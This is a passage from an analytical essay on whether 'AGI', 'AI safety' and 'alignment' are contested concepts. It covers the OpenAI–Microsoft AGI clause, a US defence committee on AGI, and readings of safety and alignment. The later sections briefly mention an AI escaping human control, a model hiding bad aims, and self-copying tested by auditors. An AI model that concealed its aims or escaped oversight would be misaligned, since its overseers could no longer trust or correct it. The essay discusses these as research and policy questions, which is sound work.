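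The performance and psychometric results are the most interesting to compare because both can use a well-educated adult as their standard. The performance reading requires a system to beat that adult on a chosen set of tasks, while the psychometric reading requires it to match the adult across the whole range of abilities, so excellent knowledge can't make up for a poor memory. A claim based on the performance reading sounds stronger than it is, because comparing a system to a well-educated adult suggests that it passed the harder psychometric test.

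Someone who thinks AGI has arrived could answer that the harder measures are too strict, since it may seem perverse to fail a system on puzzles if it does most of what an educated adult is paid to do. Aguilera Briones accepts that this has force but, as Gallie probably would have, treats it as an argument for choosing one definition over another, which people should make openly.

These results are the judgment of one person, Aguilera Briones, who chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring. He or she says that independent raters still need to try the method. The evidence also dates from 2024 and 2025, before Astra, and the 24% in particular is now out of date, though ARC Prize still withholds the label "AGI".

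### Contested, or only vague?

In 2026 Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, offered a simpler diagnosis, calling AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. She argues that the word usefully indicated a direction when AI was far from all of them, but that AI now meets some people's definitions and falls well short of others'. Because AI's abilities are "jagged", very strong in some areas and weak in others, the gaps between definitions could be large. If abilities had improved evenly, the differences might not have mattered, since systems would have met all the definitions at about the same time. She imagines three people who think they are discussing the same thing when one means a 2025 chatbot with tools, another an AI that could run civilisation alone, and the third a machine that works exactly like a human brain.

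Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied that ambiguity should be expected as a target gets near, and that the word remains useful. Toner also thinks that proximity exposed the problem, but they differ over whether to keep the word. People can still call something a mountain when its edge is hard to locate from the lower slopes, but that difficulty would be a reason not to sign a contract that depended on exactly where the mountain begins.

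The checks for vague and verbal disputes give Toner a good deal of support. If her three people could not say "AGI", they might find that they agreed about every existing system. Huang and Marcus would probably still disagree, but largely about facts, such as how reliably Astra performs outside benchmarks. In the democracy case, the remaining disagreement was about what citizens are owed. People also disagree about which AI abilities are worth building, but that is a smaller share of the argument over AGI.

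Academics with no product to sell have the same dispute. In a 2026 essay in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued that AGI is already here by reasonable standards, including Turing's. They pointed out that general intelligence can't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no human has either. Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro replied that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with real flexibility. Neither side seems merely confused, since Chen's side has a good point about double standards and Marcus's side has a good point about how easily developers can game a benchmark.

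Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew a more radical conclusion in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). They argue that the word creates an illusion of agreement about what the field is for, and that researchers should pursue more specific and more varied goals. If they are right, condition VII fails for research, because the contest hides differences it was supposed to bring out. People could still argue over whether AGI has arrived if researchers adopted the proposal, but less would depend on the answer.

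### A contract that depended on the word

For several years, a lot of money depended on the meaning of "AGI". Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI said that it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies. Under a term known as the AGI clause, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI reached AGI. The developer Simon Willison (2026) traced the changes to these terms in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's Charter already defined AGI by reference to "most economically valuable work", but that is hard for two companies to check, especially when Microsoft would lose its rights if the definition were met.

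In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set a financial test for AGI. The companies would count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This is an odd account of intelligence, but the companies only needed to know when Microsoft had received its return. Because the reported test concerned the *ability* to generate the profits, somebody would still have had to forecast them.

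According to TechRadar, OpenAI alone could declare AGI until October 2025. OpenAI (2025) then announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any such declaration. Microsoft would keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. It would keep its rights to confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first, and its rights to models and products through 2032, even if AGI came earlier. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI itself before any declaration, limits on computing power would apply. The companies said in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI hadn't changed, but the announcements don't include it.

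On 27 April 2026 the companies replaced these terms. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and The Verge both inferred from that phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied. The companies haven't publicly explained the change, so it doesn't prove that they found the definition unworkable. But they stopped making the payments depend on it about four months before Brockman said he thought OpenAI had reached AGI. Under the October terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel, and its decision could have affected the revenue payments.

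### A law that leaves it undefined

The US defence act for fiscal year 2026, by contrast, uses the word without defining it. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior officials by April 2026. The committee must plan for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", study which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and develop defences against their use of it. The section mentions AGI four times but defines only "artificial intelligence", using a definition from an earlier law, and "innovation ecosystem".

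A separate Senate bill, introduced that July (U.S. Congress, 2025), would have called its committee the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The enacted law uses a broader name, which probably helps because the committee can study advanced systems without first deciding what to call them.

The missing definition does little harm here. The committee has to meet every three months and report by 31 January 2027, and its authority ends that December. Nobody gains a right, pays a penalty or loses a licence when AGI arrives. Officials who disagree about the word can describe several possible systems and plan for each. The lack of a definition would matter much more if Congress later used the word to decide which companies needed a permit or when emergency powers began.

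### What drafters can do instead

When a contract or law depends on the word, the simplest remedy is to stipulate a definition. Two companies can agree that "AGI" means a certain level of profit even if neither believes that profit defines intelligence, because they only need to know what they owe each other. Another name, such as "the profit threshold", would be better, since outsiders might otherwise take a payment under the contract as proof that AGI had arrived. Stipulation is harder to justify in a public law, which binds people who never agreed to the definition.

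Another option is to name an adjudicator, as Microsoft and OpenAI did in 2025. This helps when nobody can write the whole test in advance, but it moves the dispute to the choice of judges and the standards they apply. Aguilera Briones's audit is useful here because it covers who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone can check or appeal it, and who may revise the rule. The October announcement assigned certification to experts but didn't specify who would appoint them. Courts have made "negligence" workable over many cases. A panel that expects to decide once has no earlier cases to learn from, so it needs a fuller written standard than a court would.

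The last option is to replace the word with a date or a measurable threshold. A date is the clearest, and in April 2026 the companies chose dates and a payment cap. But a date stays fixed whatever happens to the technology, so one side may do badly if progress is much faster or slower than expected. A threshold is tied to the technology, but drafters have to describe the measurement in detail. If a contract had released a payment when a model scored 90% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have failed on the standard harness and passed with the adapter, and the parties would have argued over which software settings counted. Limits on computing power are easier to check, but they measure the size of a training run rather than what the resulting system can do, so more efficient training could make them obsolete.

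Toner suggests naming the change people care about, such as AI that fully automates AI research, or AI that can maintain its own energy and chip supply without humans. These milestones would also need definitions, and people would argue about borderline cases. But a legislator worried about AI research running without people could write a rule about that even if Huang and Marcus still disagreed about "AGI".

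## Testing "AI safety" and "alignment", and what follows for policy and research

Nobody expects AI safety to arrive on a particular day, as people expect AGI to. The phrase names both a property of AI systems and a field of research, and people disagree about what belongs in either. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, separate three readings of the field's name:

- the any-harm reading, on which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems;
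- the catastrophe reading, on which the field is wholly or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems, such as humanity losing control of them;
- the engineering reading, on which AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, and work counts if it uses that discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating their risk.

They suspect that many researchers would accept the any-harm reading if asked. But they argue that, in practice, people in the field often treat work on algorithmic bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal, which makes sense only on the catastrophe reading.

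The engineering reading of "AI safety" limits which methods belong to the field more than which harms it covers. Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". He counts discrimination and threats to democratic institutions among the harms, but he wants the field to build on methods that already work in safety-critical industries.

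The verdicts below, like those on "AGI", come from applying Gallie's conditions afresh. A company that calls its model safe is praising it (I), but engineers also use the word neutrally. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, some researchers define safety as staying within a set of allowed states. A small drone, for example, is safe if it doesn't hit the ceiling. Safety has several parts (II), including the kind of harm, its severity, its likelihood and who suffers it. People can rank a small chance of extinction above widespread discrimination, or the reverse, without absurdity (III). The concept is also open (IV), since the engineers who wrote safety standards for trains and power stations could hardly have listed emotional dependence on a chatbot as a hazard.

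People use "AI safety" against one another (V). At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the US vice president, Kamala Harris, described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and asked whether that was "not existential for her". In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) interprets this as a challenge to the summit's emphasis on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or future.

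### Several families, one name

It is much less clear that the camps share an exemplar (VI). *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of work on existential risk from AI, dates the start of formal research to the 2000s and concentrates on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, gives a different history in Albergotti (2024), *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*. She says that academic researchers first worked out what safe algorithmic systems would require, that technology companies' trust and safety teams built on this, and that the work was always broad. Safety engineers have an older tradition. Their "safety case", a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, began in the British nuclear industry more than sixty years ago.

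*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues about accidents in machine learning, is probably the nearest thing to a common ancestor. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite it as an example of the any-harm reading. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe it as turning Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's concerns into a technical agenda. Each side finds its own priorities in the same work, as people do with an exemplar. But researchers on algorithmic bias have their own landmark papers, such as Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study of facial recognition, and have little reason to trace their work to Amodei's.

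Unlike the two children in Evnine's example, these claimants come from different families. "AI safety" therefore resembles "art", for which Gallie had to allow several exemplars. Van der Burg proposed instead that a shared ideal could unify a concept. The obvious ideal here is that AI should harm nobody, but using it would take a side in the dispute, because it is the any-harm reading.

### Concept creep and boundary objects

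Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, think the concept of AI safety has stretched. The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 to describe how harm-related concepts gradually widen. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant repeated, intentional aggression by children against weaker children. It then expanded horizontally, to new kinds of cases such as adults at work, and vertically, to milder cases such as unintentional or one-off acts.

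Fearnley and Habli compare current talk about AI with a baseline from safety science, which defines a safe system as one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They find that the concept of safety has crept horizontally, to include systemic injustice and human extinction, and vertically, so that harm to health, which used to mean injury and severe psychological damage, now extends to users' moods and emotional wellbeing. They attribute much of this creep to the technology, since almost anybody can talk to a chatbot about almost anything, while the ways a nuclear power station fails are fairly well understood.

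They don't judge whether the change is good overall. A wider concept encourages developers to specify which harms they have considered, but it has also divided the field and may make it easier for companies to "safetywash", or present general improvements in their models as advances in safety.

Fearnley and Habli support their account with statements from researchers, governments and institutes, not with counts of how usage changed over time. The result depends heavily on which earlier usage serves as the baseline. Compared with usage in safety science, extinction is a late addition. But Albergotti writes that for most of the previous decade a small group used "AI safety" for largely theoretical catastrophic risks, while people working on bias thought of themselves as belonging to separate fields. If that group's usage is the baseline, bias is the later addition. If Nelson's history is right,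 the catastrophe camp has narrowed the term. We can't choose the baseline from evidence about usage, because the camps disagree about whose term it was.

Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", something that different communities can use together because they share a loose understanding of it, even though each interprets it differently. His example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered civil rights, disruption to jobs, biosecurity and foreign developers' training of models, so people with quite different worries could each find something in it to support.

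Researchers seem to cooperate less. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within a single field. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. The separation may be less severe, since they sorted papers by keywords, and just over half of the authors with two or more papers had work that matched keywords from both fields. Researchers can also learn from rivals without co-writing papers. But competition is unlikely to produce the benefit that condition VII requires if the competitors seldom interact.

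### Choosing a meaning

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask what "AI safety" *should* mean, an approach philosophers call conceptual engineering. They want a concept that explains why typical AI safety projects belong to one field and that helps to reduce harm from AI.

On the first purpose, they argue that the narrower readings exclude work everyone regards as central. Much technical research, such as testing how models respond to hostile inputs, uses existing systems and has no special connection with catastrophe. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their training text contained such things. The engineering reading would exclude proposals to license large models and theoretical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power.

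For the second purpose, they imagine three research communities, each organised around one reading. The any-harm community supports whatever it expects to reduce harm most, while the other two automatically exclude some useful projects and experts. If preventing catastrophe is the best way to reduce harm, the any-harm community will prioritise it anyway. The any-harm reading still excludes some AI research, such as work on who may legitimately hold power over AI or on how AI could enable new kinds of political representation.

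The weak point is that these imaginary communities follow their priorities perfectly. A name helps determine who belongs to a field, but a broad field can still spend its money badly. Yudkowsky told Albergotti in 2024 that he wanted separate names for "having AIs not kill everyone" and "have AIs used by banks make fair loans", since different problems usually need different thinking. He also suspected that people working on bias were broadening every term for preventing extinction to stop that work. Albergotti similarly argues that the US agency for workplace safety would struggle if it also had to prevent discrimination and retrain people who had lost their jobs. Neither side offers evidence about whether broad or specialised fields prevent more harm.

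The choice of name also depends on who chooses the purpose. Reducing harm of every kind favours the any-harm reading from the start, while someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction would judge the names by that aim. Conceptual engineering doesn't end the dispute, but it turns a dispute about a word into one about what the word is for, which is progress because people can then argue openly about priorities.

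Yudkowsky's proposal would also test whether the dispute is verbal. With separate names, nobody would need to argue about whether fair lending is "really" AI safety, but much of the disagreement would remain. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) suggest that among the root differences are how likely each camp thinks AI is to escape human control, and whether to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, or to prioritize those who already bear the heaviest burdens. The first disagreement is about facts and the second is about values, and people could have both without using the phrase "AI safety".

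### Two standards of safety, and two new names

Wang compares two American policy documents to show how the choice of meaning for "safety" can affect policy. The 2022 White House Blueprint called for "safe and effective" systems. It addressed unintended harm in ordinary use, including discrimination, and recommended independent audits. California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024, was mainly meant to stop certain AI models from causing mass casualties or very large financial damage.

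As Wang points out, a model could be safe by one standard and not by the other. A large model that unfairly marks down women when ranking job applicants would fail the Blueprint's standard, but this fault alone wouldn't make it unsafe under SB 1047. Another model might pass every audit for bias and still help an attacker kill thousands of people. Neither document ever bound a company, because the Blueprint was only guidance and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected partly that the bill selected models by their size and cost without considering the risks of their uses.

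The UK then renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that June the US Commerce Department renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Fearnley and Habli note that the British institute had previously listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among "safety-relevant properties". When the British government announced the new name, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

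The usual distinction between safety and security doesn't explain this change. Habli assigns unintended harm to safety and malicious harm to security, and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) also defines safety by unintended harm. Taken literally, "security" would exclude the accident the catastrophe camp fears most, an AI escaping control without anyone intending it. The American name avoids the problem because it refers to neither safety nor harm. A government can decide what an institute works on, but people who think bias is a safety issue can reply that the institute no longer covers all of AI safety.

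### Is "alignment" one concept or two?

Some researchers preferred "alignment" because they found "AI safety" too weak. The article *AI alignment* points out that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that stay up. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) says the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016, in research on controlling highly advanced future systems. It spread once developers needed a word for getting language models to follow instructions.

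*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a blog post by a researcher on existential risk from AI, distinguishes two meanings of "alignment". An AI has intent alignment if it behaves as someone intended, and value alignment if it acts according to someone's values. A translation app needs only intent alignment, but an agent that acts on its own initiative, without approval for each step, may need value alignment.

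Intent alignment and alignment with moral values can each exist without the other. Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, imagines that everybody accepts one moral theory and engineers have built it into every robot. A family sends its robot out for the weekly shopping and never sees it again, because the theory requires the robot to help people in greater need. The robot acts on values that everyone shares but is useless to its owners. Baum also imagines terrorists whose system attacks power grids and other essential services exactly as they intend, so its intent alignment is perfect even though the values it serves are terrible.

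By Chalmers's test, intent alignment and value alignment are two concepts. People who stop using "aligned" and describe the shopping robot in other words can agree on everything it did and failed to do. Intent alignment still raises hard questions, such as whether the developer's or the user's intentions matter, but a research team can choose an answer and proceed. Value alignment depends on what is good or fair, and people would disagree about that even if nobody had ever built a computer. Like "negligence" in van der Burg's account, it is contested because of the ideal behind it, but it lacks the centuries of court decisions that have contained the dispute over negligence.

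The best case for treating "alignment" as a single contested concept comes from its history. Baum traces the concern to Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". One side can emphasise the purpose put into the machine, another what people really desire, and a third can ask who "we" are. Wiener's warning is a better exemplar than anything "AI safety" has. It suggests that even though "alignment" has two meanings, researchers can still really disagree about which one continues Wiener's project.

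Jha and colleagues find three ideals, which differ partly in what people want to align. Task reliability concerns whether a system's outputs are what its developers want. Social judiciousness concerns whether a system, in the setting where people use it, creates or worsens harmful trends. Takeover avoidance concerns what very powerful future systems would aim at. These ideals can conflict. For example, making a model state fewer falsehoods reduces misinformation, but it also makes the model more competent, which could be dangerous if the model is hiding bad aims.

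Jha and colleagues conclude that no single ideal could unify the three, just as nothing can be both red all over and green all over. This inference is too hasty, because parts of one concept can conflict. A reform can increase participation in a democracy while making governments harder to remove, and Gallie took participation and the power to remove governments to be parts of one concept. His conditions II and III would lead us to expect such conflicts. Jha and colleagues also leave it to future research to measure how often reducing falsehoods strengthens abilities that a deceptive model could use. Their argument still gives researchers a good reason to specify which ideal they mean, whether or not the three belong to one concept.

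### An empty word, or an overfull one

*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) compares "alignment" to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a term with no fixed meaning that different groups can rally around while each gives it its own content. Hardly anyone objects to aligning AI with human values in general. Objections begin when a developer writes instructions for the people who rate a model's answers, because the developer then has to decide which values matter and who defines them.

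LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, think "alignment" has too many meanings. In public it suggests moral harmony between machines and people, while in technical work it often means something narrow, such as training a model on people's preferences between answers. Developers can benefit from the first meaning and retreat to the second when challenged. LaCroix and colleagues don't claim that speakers always intend this, because the incentives can produce the same effect when everyone is sincere. This is a serious rival to Gallie's explanation, since it attributes the confusion to funding and publicity. It fits company announcements better than arguments between academics, who often say which meaning they prefer.

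Much of the research literature leaves its key terms too vague to dispute. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers on value alignment and found that most don't define values. Many use "preferences" instead, which can reduce a complicated, culturally specific idea to a choice between two answers. A use that its author never stated can hardly meet condition V, because rivals can't understand or resist it.

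### What researchers should do differently

The simplest remedy is for researchers to state which conception they are using. Jha and colleagues ask them to specify what they are aligning and to what. The same information would help regulators. Jha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent but doesn't distinguish between kinds of alignment when it discusses audits. An auditor might therefore test whether a model can copy itself to other computers when the regulator was worried about racial bias.

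Researchers should also avoid comparing scores that rest on different conceptions. Kirk and colleagues contrast Google's work on its LaMDA chatbot, where raters received detailed definitions based on the company's principles, with an Anthropic study that deliberately left "harmful" for participants to interpret. If 5% of answers were rated harmful in one study and 10% in the other, that would not show that the first model was twice as safe. Disagreement between raters isn't comparable either, because it is an error to reduce under Google's approach but may be a finding under Anthropic's.

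A third step is to separate the engineering question from the question of whose values count. Researchers can measure how closely a model follows its raters' judgments without deciding whether those raters were the right people to ask. The separation is never complete, as Baum warns, because the right method depends partly on the goal. Choosing to average everyone's preferences, for example, is also a choice about how to treat minorities.

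Technical work can go ahead without an agreed definition of safety, as long as its conclusions keep the meaning the researchers stipulated. The researchers at the NSF workshop had no single definition, but they could still define a set of safe states and try to show that a drone would stay inside it. Such a result holds whatever anyone thinks about justice or extinction, and much good research on intent alignment is similar. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that AI developers have often lost track of the stipulated meaning by assuming that a system is safe because it does what they intended. Safety engineers distinguish the two, because a system can meet every requirement and still hurt people. Baum deliberately defines safety as freedom from harmful malfunctions, so he accepts that the terrorists' system may be perfectly safe. His readers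 can follow that because he explains it, but a legislator who saw only the word "safe" on a certificate would be badly misled.
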